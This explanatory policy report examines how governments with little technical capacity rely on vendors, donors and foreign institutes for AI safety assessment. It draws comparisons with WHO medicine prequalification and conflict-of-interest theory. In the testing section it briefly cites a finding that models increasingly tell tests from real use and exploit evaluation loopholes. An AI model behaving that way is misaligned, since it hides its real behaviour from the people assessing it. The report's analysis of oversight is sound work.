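# When governments with little technical capacity rely on vendors and donors for AI safety assessment

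## What an AI safety assessment involves and which states cannot do one

An AI safety assessment systematically judges whether an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include laboratory tests before release and checks after people start relying on the system. A few governments employ engineers who can do much of this work. Most do not, and get tests, draft policies and training from AI companies, other governments, development banks, UN agencies and foundations, each of which has its own interests in the result.

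A government relies on someone else's assessment when it gives that assessment weight but keeps responsibility for the decision. This is common and often sensible. Dependence is worse, because the government has no practical way to question or replace the assessment. The difference lies in which parts of an assessment the government can do, or at least check, for itself.

Suppose a company offers a health ministry in a lower-middle-income country a chatbot that would talk to patients by phone, ask about their symptoms and tell them whether to stay at home, see a nurse or go to hospital. The company points out that the underlying language model scores well on medical exam questions. The ministry has to decide whether to accept the offer.

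### From choosing the harms to watching the system in use

A safety assessment begins with deciding which harms to look for. For a health chatbot, the gravest error is to tell a patient with meningitis to rest, but sending every cough to a district hospital with forty beds also does damage. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, notes that the error to avoid depends on the use: a bias audit of a lending system might try to maximise correct approvals, while one in health care might try to minimise missed cases. Foreign laboratories don't know local details such as how many beds the hospital has. Choosing the harms takes doctors, nurses and patients more than computer scientists, and a country can do it well without AI engineers.

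Next the ministry needs access. Anyone can type questions into a chatbot, but finding out why it answers as it does takes the data behind the model, the company's standing instructions to it and the records of real conversations. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes how Amnesty International set out to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link government records about the same person. Amnesty could not get access, so it published its method and its human-rights findings instead of an audit. Dias notes that an American law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, also bars companies from giving personal communications to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form, unless a treaty or a special agreement allows it. A ministry whose patients' conversations are stored on an American company's servers may therefore be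 unable to read them.

Then comes testing. Five kinds of test, or of things that people call tests, come up constantly:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand written cases with the right advice for each.
- Red teaming is deliberate attack, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, say by coaxing the chatbot into recommending a lethal dose.
- An audit is a structured examination of a system, or of the organisation that runs it, which either checks the developer's own evaluations or starts afresh.
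- Certification is a formal statement by some body that a product, an organisation or a professional meets set requirements.
- A field evaluation measures what happens when real patients and nurses use the system in real clinics.

A ministry can easily mistake one of these for another. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is a case in point: a certificate under it covers an organisation's procedures and paperwork and, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard stress, leaves the behaviour of any particular system untouched. The company's examination score has a different defect. It belongs to the model, whereas the ministry is buying a whole system, with a telephone interface, filters and instructions wrapped around that model. Singapore's safety institute makes this distinction in work that the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in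 AI measurement* (2026) summarises, and recommends tests that mirror the way people interact with the entire system. (The AI Security Institute is the British government's own testing body.)

Someone must then interpret the results. Suppose that in testing the chatbot catches 95 percent of emergencies and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of other callers. Among 100,000 callers, of whom 1,000 have an emergency, it will miss 50 emergencies and send 10,850 people to hospital, of whom only 950, fewer than one in ten, need to be there. Someone who saw only the 95 percent figure could easily miss this. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that their audits repeatedly find performance claims that no longer hold once the auditor accounts for how common the condition is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from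 real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a clean result means little to a reader who does not know how the testers obtained it.

Deciding whether to use the chatbot means comparing it with what patients have now, which in some districts is no doctor within a day's travel. A system with a known error rate may well be better than that. France's evaluation institute advises testers who are short of time and money to settle first which decision the work will inform and which results would change it. The AI Security Institute passes on the same advice.

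The ministry must be able to enforce a refusal by withholding a licence, demanding changes or switching the service off. It also has to monitor the system in use, because the company can update it, and a chatbot that passed in March may be running a different model by June. Specialised institutions leave out this monitoring more often than any other step. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the mandates of the new AI safety institutes include no monitoring after deployment.

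### Low capacity

A low-capacity state is one that can neither carry out nor check at least one of these steps itself. A ministry that cannot run a red-team exercise is in a far stronger position if it can read the report, ask for the transcripts and repeat a sample of the attacks than if it can only file the report.

National wealth only roughly predicts capacity. Britain ranks near the top by most measures. Its science ministry, DSIT, reports that the AI Security Institute has over a hundred technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, but the institute's access to those models depends on agreements with the developers. Rich states are weakest at enforcement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the European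 Union, that host no frontier developer. Almost every evaluation body it identifies lacks the power to act on its own findings, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU has a binding requirement for model developers to carry out evaluations. Kenya and Nigeria, meanwhile, are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample.

Argentina enforced the law against an AI system without much of a testing apparatus. Civil-society groups challenged the facial-recognition system that the city of Buenos Aires used to find fugitives, and the court ordered technical examinations. The law allowed the system to search only for people on the fugitive list, but the examinations documented searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on it. The court ultimately ruled the system unconstitutional. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count the case among the few real examinations of a deployed system in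 Latin America, and it happened because a judge could compel access.

Poor states already have AI systems to assess. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* (2026) draws on a survey of governments in 60 economies. Thailand uses AI to look for tuberculosis and lung cancer in chest X-rays, the Democratic Republic of Congo uses it to help correct state examinations, and Uganda has an assistant that answers civil servants' personnel questions. In low-income economies, 58 percent of governments named the lack of AI policies as a barrier, so some of them already run AI systems without rules to judge them by.

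### Money, machines and membership

The most widely circulated figures on the capacity gap are budgets. Dias compares initial trust and safety allocations of about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil with 2025 allocations of $82 million for the United States' safety institute, $65 million for Britain's, $51 million for the EU's and $36.5 million for Canada's. Several of these numbers need correcting.

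The $82 million was a request, made in a budget submission to Congress. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's slides (2026) list $11.0 million for the centre. For the other institutes, Dias cites a paper from October 2024, written before the year in question began. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* gives £100 million for Britain, "secured until 2030", which covers several years.

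| State | Published figure | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $82m | Request to Congress for fiscal 2025 (Dias) |
| United States | $11.0m | Level in June 2026, with $28.0m planned for fiscal 2027 (NIST) |
| Britain | $65m | Allocation for 2025 (Dias) |
| Britain | £100m | Total until 2030 (CFG) |
| EU | $51m | Allocation for 2025 (Dias) |
| Canada | $36.5m | Allocation for 2025 (Dias) |
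| Brazil | $7m | Initial allocation for trust and safety (Dias) |
| India | $2m | Initial allocation for trust and safety (Dias) |

The American institute has about forty times India's funding if we use the request. With the later figure, the ratio falls to between five and six, and Brazil comes close to the American centre. Comparing spending within each country may be more informative. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put India's national AI mission at roughly $1.25 billion and Brazil's AI plan at about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5 percent of the Brazilian sum, or at most about $21 million, going to oversight and governance. Both governments have money for AI and have chosen to spend very little of it on assessment.

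The other cost people cite is computing. Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a large benchmark suite from 2022, tested 30 models on 42 scenarios using 17.4 million queries. Dias reports that this took $38,001 in fees for the closed models and an estimated 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones, or more than two years on a single chip. The prices Dias took from Google's cloud service in December 2025 ranged from about $500 a month for the weakest processors to $64,000 for the strongest. At the lowest price, 19,500 hours would cost about $13,000, though weaker chips would need more time to do the same work. The closed-model fees alone equal nearly two percent of India's allocation.

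Practitioners whom Dias interviewed in Africa, Asia and Latin America called the shortage of computing power a major obstacle. It surely is for testing large models from end to end, but probably not for the health ministry, because a few thousand test conversations with one chatbot cost little. The ministry is short of clinicians with the time to write the test cases and judge the answers in every language that patients will use.

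Even fewer states belong to the international bodies where testers agree on methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on long-term priorities. The AI Security Institute lists the network's members as of July 2026 as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only developing country among them. The United States announced Kenya's membership in September 2024, when Italy and Germany had also looked like candidates, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. India and China have their own safety bodies but are not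 members.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure capacity step by step. It grades 24 countries on 22 indicators, from tier S at the top to tier D, using public documents up to the end of August 2026, and gives no overall scores or rankings. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh lead the programme behind it, which belongs to the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. The programme's contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei.

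High-income countries are clearly ahead. The upper-middle-income group and the combined lower-middle- and low-income group are at a similar, much lower level, and the latter is especially weak in technical testing and in assigning responsibility. Income still leaves much of the variation unexplained. About two-thirds of the 24 countries have what the team calls relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, fewer than 40 percent have them for red teaming and audit, around a quarter for incident reporting, and about a fifth for controlling deployment.

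The comparison by income is limited because the lowest group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, and the team chose countries partly for the availability of public information. A "no" means only that researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. Most low-income countries are not included, and they are presumably where researchers would find the least evidence.

What all this measures is disputed. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia in ten years. They argue that the root problem is funding, because capacity develops where someone pays for audits, and nobody with leverage demands them. They write for the Eticas Foundation, which carries out such audits and so has an interest in that conclusion. Part of the argument holds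 up well. One interviewee told Dias that the companies commissioning this work in developing countries are mainly those with clients abroad, and that rules in the Global North drive their interest.

But a lack of money does not explain the Telangana case, where Amnesty had resources but no access. Nor does it explain why the public cannot read two audits that Eticas completed of Latin American systems, one that scores children for welfare risk and one that matches job seekers to vacancies. Somebody paid for both audits, but they have never been released. More funding would produce more audits, but auditors would still need a legal right of access, and the law would have to require publication of the results.

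### Who fills the gaps

Four kinds of supplier offer to do the missing steps, and the first is companies. The vendor of the chatbot will provide its own test results, and a rival may do the same. Companies also give away tools, such as Anthropic's Petri, which automates parts of a technical evaluation, and they pay for training. Google, for example, put $1 billion into Africa's digital economy over five years, some of it for courses and certificates.

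Foreign governments supply much of the same. Britain publishes its testing software, Inspect, free of charge. Germany's development agency, GIZ, worked with Eticas on thirteen light-touch assessments of AI systems in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia-Pacific, which Eticas declines to call audits. China can now also work through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, and *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, names Ethiopia among the founders. Ethiopia does not belong to the testers' network that includes Kenya.

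Development banks and UN agencies often pay for AI systems as well as advice about them. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit of Robot Laura, a program that predicts which Brazilian hospital patients will deteriorate, and in 2020 it paid for a set of rules on contact-tracing technology for Latin America. UNESCO has published a guide to red teaming, and the UN is setting up a Global Fund for AI to give every country a minimum of skills, data and computing power.

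The last group consists of foundations, charities and advisory institutes. Tattle, an Indian civil-society organisation, gathered native Hindi speakers to write test prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes. Partnership on AI writes policy advice for developing countries, and its policy steering committee includes people from Microsoft and Apple.

These suppliers provide evaluations, policies and training. Evaluations replace the ministry's own testing and, if the ministry cannot read them critically, its interpretation of the results too. Policies, which include draft laws, guidelines and risk frameworks, determine in advance which harms count and what powers officials have. Training is supposed to let officials judge the evaluations and policies, and how far it can do so depends on its length and content. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that teaches officials in Southeast Asia, gave Indonesia's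 directorate-level officials two days of training and the managers who carry out policy four. Four days is enough to learn what to ask about a vendor's test report, but hardly enough to learn how to run the test.

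## Relying on another authority's assessment: the practice in medicines

Small medicines regulators have long been in much the same position as those officials. Few could run a clinical trial or send inspectors to a factory on another continent, yet they must decide which imported pills and vaccines may go on sale. They rely on other people's assessments, under written rules. The practice failed badly once, in 2004, and a government that wants to adopt it for AI can learn from both the rules and the failure.

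### Reliance, recognition and dependence

The World Health Organization's *Good Reliance Practices* (WHO, 2021) gives the most exact definitions of reliance and recognition. Under reliance, a regulator may use an assessment from another regulator or trusted institution but remains responsible for its own decision. WHO treats recognition as a special, more formal kind of reliance, in which a regulator accepts another regulator's decision without further assessment. Recognition usually needs a binding law or treaty, and it should rest on evidence that the other regulator's requirements are strict enough to meet the relying regulator's own.

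WHO says that reliance does not imply dependence, but it does not define dependence. Reliance and recognition are ways a regulator can use a foreign assessment. A regulator that does either is also dependent if it has no practical alternative to that assessment.

A regulator that may refuse any foreign approval but never has is, on paper, relying on foreign regulators rather than depending on them. Its record is weak evidence of whether this is true in practice, because the products that reach it have already passed a strict review and few deserve refusal. If one in fifty did, for some local reason, a careful regulator would still have a 36 percent chance of finding nothing to refuse among its first 50 applications. An unbroken run of approvals would look suspicious only after about 200 applications, when the chance of finding nothing to refuse is under 2 percent. The regulator's correspondence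 is better evidence, since a regulator that questions manufacturers, demands stability data for a hot climate or rewrites a label is using its judgement. If nobody on its staff can read the reports critically, it depends on the foreign regulator, even if the statute lets it refuse.

National regulators in the European Union are in the opposite situation. EU-wide approvals bind the member states, so Germany cannot refuse a medicine that the EU has approved centrally. But Germany does not depend on another authority's assessment, because it has enough assessors to redo the work and to object before the decision.

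Counting approvals can also mislead. WHO recommends relying on the original assessment, but accepts that a regulator will sometimes rely on a decision that was itself based on another authority's assessment. Approvals from two neighbouring countries may therefore both be based on a single assessment made elsewhere.

Reliance can also turn into dependence. APACMed (2026), a trade association of medical technology companies in Asia and the Pacific, reports that deskilling among reviewers was a recurring concern at its workshop on reliance. Its members gain from faster approvals, so the association had little reason to exaggerate the problem. WHO's remedy is for regulators to keep their own experts working in areas where they do not rely on others, such as monitoring side effects, policing the market and overseeing local factories.

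### How a small regulator approves a medicine

WHO does much of the assessing itself. In 2001 the UN began a pilot project to check the HIV, tuberculosis and malaria medicines that its agencies were buying, according to MSF Access Campaign's *Two Cipla AIDS Drugs Removed from WHO Prequalification List*. WHO runs the scheme, which is called prequalification. A manufacturer submits a dossier on its product, WHO's assessors review it, and inspectors check the manufacturing site. If the product meets the standard, WHO adds it to a public list that UN agencies use when they buy. WHO has now cleared nearly 1,750 products, including some for emergency use only, according to its *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), the annual report for 2025.

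A place on the list does not allow anyone to sell the medicine in, say, Zambia. Zambia's own regulator must still register it. Since 2013 WHO has offered a faster route, the collaborative registration procedure, which WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* sets out. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer applies to the national regulator and lets WHO share its file.
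2. The regulator agrees to use the procedure for that product.
3. WHO opens its assessment reports, inspection findings and test results on a secure website. Only officials whom the regulator has designated can see them, under a duty of confidentiality.
4. These officials check that the product is the one WHO assessed, and review as much more as they think necessary.
5. The regulator decides within 90 days of getting access, and tells WHO and the manufacturer within another 30.

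Some WHO documents count the 90 days differently. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medical products* gives the aim as 90 working days, or just over four months.

The manufacturer's consent in the first step is important. WHO runs a parallel procedure for medicines that a strict national regulator, rather than WHO, has assessed, and under that procedure the manufacturer decides whether sharing is possible at all (WHO, 2018).

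For the fourth step, *Good Reliance Practices* describes four depths of review. In the lightest, the regulator checks that the product is the same one the foreign authority assessed, with the same ingredients, strength, manufacturing process, suppliers and intended use. WHO expects every relying regulator to do at least this. In the second, the regulator confirms that the foreign conclusions apply locally, for instance that the tablets survive the heat and that patients do not commonly take another medicine that interferes with them. In the third, it re-examines part of the data, using the foreign report as a guide. In the fourth, it divides the work with other regulators, as several in southern Africa do.

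WHO separately grades how much a regulator can be trusted to do, using its Global Benchmarking Tool. According to the Gates Foundation, which helped pay for it, the tool has about 300 indicators in nine areas, such as laboratory testing and clinical trial oversight. WHO gives regulators maturity levels from 1 to 4, one for medicines and one for vaccines. Level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system, which the Gates Foundation calls the minimum for local oversight.

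WHO also keeps a list of authorities that others can rely on. At the end of 2025, it included 41 regulators in 38 countries. The list replaced an older category, the "stringent" regulator, which WHO defined by membership of an international body for harmonising drug rules or by close ties to a member. Indonesia's regulator, which the old definition left out, joined the list in 2025 after an evaluation of its performance.

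At the end of 2025, 62 of WHO's 194 member states had a regulator at level 3 or above, or on the list at least provisionally. That leaves 132 states, or 68 percent. It would be wrong to call all of them weak, because WHO had assessed regulatory systems in only 98 states since 2016, and most of the 132 are states that it had not benchmarked. The trend in Africa is clearer. The WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) counted two regulators at level 3 in 2018 and seven in 2025. Mozambique became the tenth African country at that level in August 2026, according to a WHO release in WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*. (WHO's African region does not include Egypt, which is one of the ten.)

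WHO worked closely with Mozambique's regulator to fix its gaps and then graded the result, so it had some stake in a good grade. A new group of outside experts now advises WHO on whether its findings support each rating.

### How much time reliance saves

Relying on another authority's assessment saves a lot of time. The best-known comparison, *An overview of WHO prequalification* by the research group Rethink Priorities, puts national registration at a median of 90 days under the collaborative procedure and about two years otherwise. The two years is an estimate, which Rethink Priorities considers conservative, but manufacturers may well choose the procedure for products they expect to pass easily, which would exaggerate the time saved. By WHO's count, 38 diagnostic tests went through the procedure in 2025, in 71 days on average. Zambia approved lenacapavir, a new drug for preventing HIV,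 after 12 working days of review in November 2025, and Zimbabwe took 18. These two times are records and not typical, because few products attract that much attention.

WHO also benefits from reliance. GHTC, a coalition that promotes global health technologies, analyzed the review times of two dozen products with Duke University and describes the results in *New report credits WHO with reforms that accelerate access to health innovations*. Prequalification took 17 months on average, but only six when WHO could build on a strict national regulator's review.

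The volume remains modest. Regulators made 198 registrations through the collaborative procedure in 2025, about three for each of the 69 national regulators in its main branch. All these figures measure speed, not how often the approvals were right. The best evidence on whether they were right comes from the occasion when many approvals rested on bad data.

### The failure of 2004

Makers of generic medicines usually show bioequivalence instead of repeating the original clinical trials. A generic tablet is bioequivalent if it delivers the same amount of drug into the blood at the same rate as the original. Indian manufacturers of generic HIV medicines hired contract laboratories to run bioequivalence studies, and WHO prequalified the medicines partly based on the results.

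On 27 May 2004 WHO took two medicines made by the Indian company Cipla off its list because of irregular paperwork at a laboratory in Bombay. Few people noticed until the *New York Times* reported it, according to aidsmap's *WHO removes Cipla AZT, 3TC products from prequalification list*. In August WHO removed three medicines made by another Indian company, Ranbaxy. aidsmap's *WHO removes three Ranbaxy antiretrovirals from prequalification list* reports that inspectors had visited Ranbaxy's contract laboratories in the preceding two weeks and found that they did not comply with international standards. Clayden's *Generic ARVs and WHO prequalification list* recounts that Ranbaxy withdrew all its remaining medicines from the list on 9 November, and that a third company, Hetero, withdrew six on 19 November. aidsmap reports that Ranbaxy withdrew seven. In total, eighteen medicines left the list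 in less than six months.

WHO stressed that it had no evidence the tablets themselves were substandard, but advised patients to switch to other prequalified medicines. After Cipla repeated its studies, WHO put both medicines back on the list (aidsmap, *Two Cipla antiretrovirals return to WHO prequalification list*).

WHO's inspectors caught the problem, but only after WHO had approved the medicines. WHO admitted in a press release, reported by the Indian news site Rediff (2004), that until then prequalification had not normally included a visit to the laboratories that did the bioequivalence studies. Richer regulators were hardly ahead, because the European Union had required inspections of contract laboratories only since May 2004, and a spokesman for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that it would tend to choose which laboratories to inspect by risk. WHO then made the visits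 routine, and its inspections still cover contract research organisations.

The states that relied on the list had little chance of finding the fault. The collaborative procedure did not yet exist, so they did not routinely receive WHO's reports, and even a full report would have described a dossier that looked sound. The evidence was in the laboratories' own records in India, and a small regulator was unlikely to send anyone there. Because all these states used one assessment, they all made the same mistake at once, and a handful of inspections could correct it for all of them.

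Ranbaxy's problems went well beyond a few careless contractors. Dinesh Thakur, an executive at the company, found that staff had fabricated test data for many products, and took the evidence to the FDA in 2005. The FDA blocked imports from two of Ranbaxy's Indian factories in 2008, and in 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges and agreed to pay $500 million. WHO's inspectors had found the first faults, but establishing their full extent required an insider and a regulator that could block access to the American market.

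### Who pays for prequalification

Rethink Priorities estimates that about half of the money for WHO's assessments comes from Unitaid, an international fund for treating HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, about 20 percent from the Gates Foundation and about 30 percent from manufacturers' fees. WHO also thanks the Global Fund, the vaccine alliance Gavi and UNICEF for their support, and all three buy or finance products that WHO assesses. The worries are that manufacturers are paying for a judgement on their own products and that donors want a large supply of cheap medicines soon.

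Both concerns have a fairly good answer. A manufacturer cannot take its fee to a more lenient assessor, as a company choosing its own auditor can, because only WHO decides what goes on WHO's list. The donors lose money and patients if the medicines do not work, so they have a strong reason to want an accurate assessment. WHO also publishes inspection reports, 111 of them in 2025, so outsiders can see at least part of its reasoning. In 2004, when HIV medicines were still in short supply, WHO removed from its list a three-drug combination that was one of the recommended first treatments in poor countries. That decision would be hard to explain if its funders' wish for cheap drugs had governed its assessments.

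Even if donor funding doesn't make WHO's assessments more lenient, it can affect which products WHO assesses. Unitaid's money goes to HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, so a country with other urgent needs has less influence over what WHO assesses. Donors can also withdraw their funding. In 2025, a year of deep cuts in foreign aid, WHO lost 35 experienced staff from the department responsible for these assessments. A small regulator that relies on WHO therefore also depends on donor budgets, on which it has no vote.

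### Could AI copy the system?

Telecommunications regulators have a simpler version of the arrangement. They must approve phones and routers before sale, and many accept a test report from an accredited foreign laboratory instead of testing the equipment again, though they still issue the approval themselves. This works because the laboratory measures something physical, such as the strength of a radio signal, against a published limit. Most questions about the safety of a chatbot have no such limit, so medicines, where the assessor must weigh evidence, are the better comparison.

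The argument for copying the medicines system has four premises:

1. The product is the same everywhere.
2. A trusted authority has licensed it.
3. The authority can share its full file.
4. The product does not change after approval.

If all four hold, a small state can base its decision on the authority's file and spend its own effort on whatever is specific to the country. If one fails, the state may be relying on an assessment of something else, or on no assessment at all.

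Relying on another authority's assessment assumes that the product is the same everywhere, which is nearly true of the AI model but often false of the system that people use. Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that a company can sell an identical model in every market while giving European customers full safety documents and everyone else the legal minimum. Building the model is the expensive part and is already done, so producing two sets of documents costs little. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so customers elsewhere get them as well. Both may be right, in which case a small state would get the safer model without the documents that prove it is safer.

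WHO's idea of sameness includes the intended use and the conditions of use, and on these points the comparison between medicines and AI fails. A foreign institute that tested only the model has not tested the telephone service that the ministry in the earlier example is buying. Even confirming that the model is the same is hard if it runs on the company's servers. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the ministry can use a checksum to confirm that it has the version the institute tested. With a closed model, it must take the company's word.

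Almost no country has a trusted authority that licenses general-purpose AI models. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the provisions they mapped are in binding law, and that no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU obliges model developers to carry out evaluations. Those states therefore have no licence for others to recognise. The EU requires developers to evaluate their own models, which is far less than having an authority examine a dossier and approve the product. Public institutes such as Britain's do test models, and a small state could rely on those tests in WHO's sense of the word. But it would be giving weight to a test report, with no foreign licensing decision behind it and no equivalent of the delisting that protected patients in 2004.

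The position is much better for AI with one narrow medical purpose. WHO has recommended software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays since 2021, and it began pilot prequalification of such products in 2026, according to its *Prequalification of Medical Devices*. WHO's technical specification, *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software*, provides for surveillance audits and for delisting products that fail them. In July 2026 the Stop TB Partnership's purchasing arm invited suppliers of this software to apply for preselection, according to i+solutions' *DIAGNOSTICS, MEDICAL DEVICES AND LABORATORY SUPPLIES PROCUREMENT NOTICES* (2026). In the same month WHO published its first interim list of 12 device regulators whose reviews others may use, according to Eglovitch's *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* (2026). The software is gaining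 an assessor, a buyer and a list of trusted regulators together, as medicines did. This is possible because it has one task, and a doctor can check whether the patient has tuberculosis.

A health chatbot falls between the two. It has a stated medical purpose, so a device regulator could in principle assess it for that purpose, but the underlying model can generate text on any subject.

Reliance also depends on the authority being able to share its full file, which is difficult even in medicines. WHO calls the lack of access to complete assessments a major barrier, and wants manufacturers to share unredacted information. Manufacturers have a reason to agree, because sharing gets their product into a market sooner. An AI company that needs no approval to sell its chatbot has no such reason, so a regulator with no licence to withhold has little to offer in exchange for the file. A ministry that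 is buying the system could make the file a condition of the contract.

Medicines companies can also use a common format for their submissions around the world, so an assessor in Harare knows where to look. AI has no equivalent in general use. A bioequivalence study is just as useful after others have read it, but a set of AI test questions loses its value if it leaks into the data developers use to train their models. An institute therefore has a good reason to keep its questions private. It could still show them to a few named officials under a duty of confidentiality, much as WHO does with its reports.

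Medicines change after approval, as manufacturers switch suppliers and alter processes. WHO assessed 138 changes to prequalified vaccines in 2025. The medicines system therefore needs manufacturers to report changes and assessors to decide whether the old conclusions still hold. WHO's guidance on reliance covers such changes for both medicines and medical devices, and IMDRF (2026), a forum of medical device regulators, has since published its own guide for devices.

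This approach is harder to apply to AI because products change quickly. WHO's 2021 recommendation on tuberculosis software rested on an analysis of three products. *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (EATG, 2025) notes that by June 2025, when WHO approved six, the makers of the original three had all released new versions. This is narrow software in a field that WHO follows closely, and general-purpose models change faster. Under the medicines timetable, an abridged WHO review would take six months and the national decision up to 90 working days, or about ten months in total. The developer might well have replaced the model before the small regulator had finished.

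A ministry can partly address this by contract, requiring the vendor to keep the assessed version running and to send notice and fresh test results before changing it. The drawback is that the old version keeps its known faults for longer. The ministry would also need a way to notice unannounced changes, but it does not need a foreign laboratory for that. A nurse who puts the same two hundred questions to the chatbot every month and compares the answers with last month's would catch many of these changes.

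## What a conflict of interest is and how it changes what a report is worth

Even if a nurse checks the chatbot every month, most of what the ministry knows about it will come from people with a stake in the ministry's decision. The vendor wants the contract, a laboratory working for the vendor wants to be hired again, and a foreign institute may answer to a government whose own companies sell chatbots. These interests don't make the reports false, but the ministry should give the reports less weight because of them, and in simple cases it can calculate how much less.

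### The definition

The standard definition comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson's *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as a patient's welfare or, in an AI safety assessment, a correct judgment of whether the system is safe enough. The secondary interest is typically money, though it may be promotion, prestige or a favour to a friend. Wanting these things is fine as long as they do not outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

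"Tends to" is slightly unfortunate, since it can suggest that most people in such a position go wrong. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, instead describes a conflict of interest as circumstances that people reasonably believe create a substantial risk of undue influence. That belief has to rest on experience of similar cases, and the conflict exists whether or not anyone is actually influenced.

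An engineer whom the vendor pays to test the health chatbot has a conflict of interest even if she is completely honest. She may well find the term insulting. Many doctors have made the same complaint to Thompson, saying they would never let money sway them. He replies that the term describes the situation and implies nothing about the person in it. Investigating motives would be intrusive and would usually fail, because outsiders cannot see them and people do not fully know their own.

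The engineer could answer, "Then judge my results, not my fee." Thompson objects that many of the people who depend on a professional's decision cannot judge it, and that those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. The engineer's answer is a good one if the ministry can rerun her test. If it can't, her situation, including her fee, is one of the few things it can observe that bear on how reliable her report is.

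Now suppose that a foreign government's institute tests the same chatbot free of charge, and that companies in that country export a rival product. Nobody has paid the institute for a result, so there would be no conflict under a rule that covered only payment. Thompson's definition does cover this case if there is a substantial risk that the export interest will influence the testers, for example because that country's trade ministry has a say in the institute's budget. A conflict creates pressure toward a particular result, in this case a fail. The ministry reading the reports should therefore give more credit to a pass from this institute than to a pass from the vendor's engineer, and less credit to a fail.

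People often confuse conflicts of interest with bias, error, corruption and capture. Bias is a lean in the judgment itself, and it can occur without a conflict. Test writers who speak only English will miss the chatbot's faults in other languages even if they have no stake in the outcome. Error has no particular direction, so a careless tester fails safe systems as well as passing dangerous ones. Corruption means that someone has given in, by taking a bribe or falsifying a result. Thompson insists that once a gift distorts a judgment, the offence is no longer a conflict of interest but something else, perhaps negligence, misconduct or bribery. Capture happens to regulators, whose decisions come over the years to serve the companies they oversee, sometimes without any bribery. A conflict of interest can lead to any of these except error, or to none of them.

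If a laboratory has a conflict of interest, a ministry can give its report less weight or ask for another test without the proof it would need to accuse the laboratory of corruption.

Thompson grades the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. Influence is more likely when the money is large relative to the person's normal income, when the relationship is long and close, and when the person has wide discretion. A laboratory technician has less room to bend a result than the researcher who designs the study, and standard methods leave less room than new ones. AI testers decide almost everything, because there are few agreed methods. The harm is greater when more people are affected, and smaller when independent reviewers can check the decision. WHO's medicines assessors, whose clients cannot shop around, have a milder conflict than the vendor's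 engineer.

### How a conflict can distort a report

An evaluator with a conflict of interest can bias a report without including any false numbers, most easily through the choice of what to test. The vendor's engineer can test the chatbot on neatly typed questions from medical textbooks and leave out voice calls on a bad line from frightened parents who mix two languages. Her results will be accurate but of little use to the ministry.

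A tester can also change the pass mark. Whether the chatbot must catch 90 or 95 percent of emergencies is a matter of judgment, and a tester who decides after seeing the results can nearly always choose a mark that the chatbot meets.

A conflict of interest can also affect what an assessor chooses to publish. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. The chart may be correct, but the customer doesn't know how many other charts the salesman chose not to show.

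Finally, the company decides whom to hire next time. The laboratory can work out, without being told, that failing a client's system may lose it future work. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, warn that outside evaluators may be lenient because they depend on continuing demand from AI companies. There is some evidence of this effect among credit rating agencies. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

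### What selective reporting costs the reader

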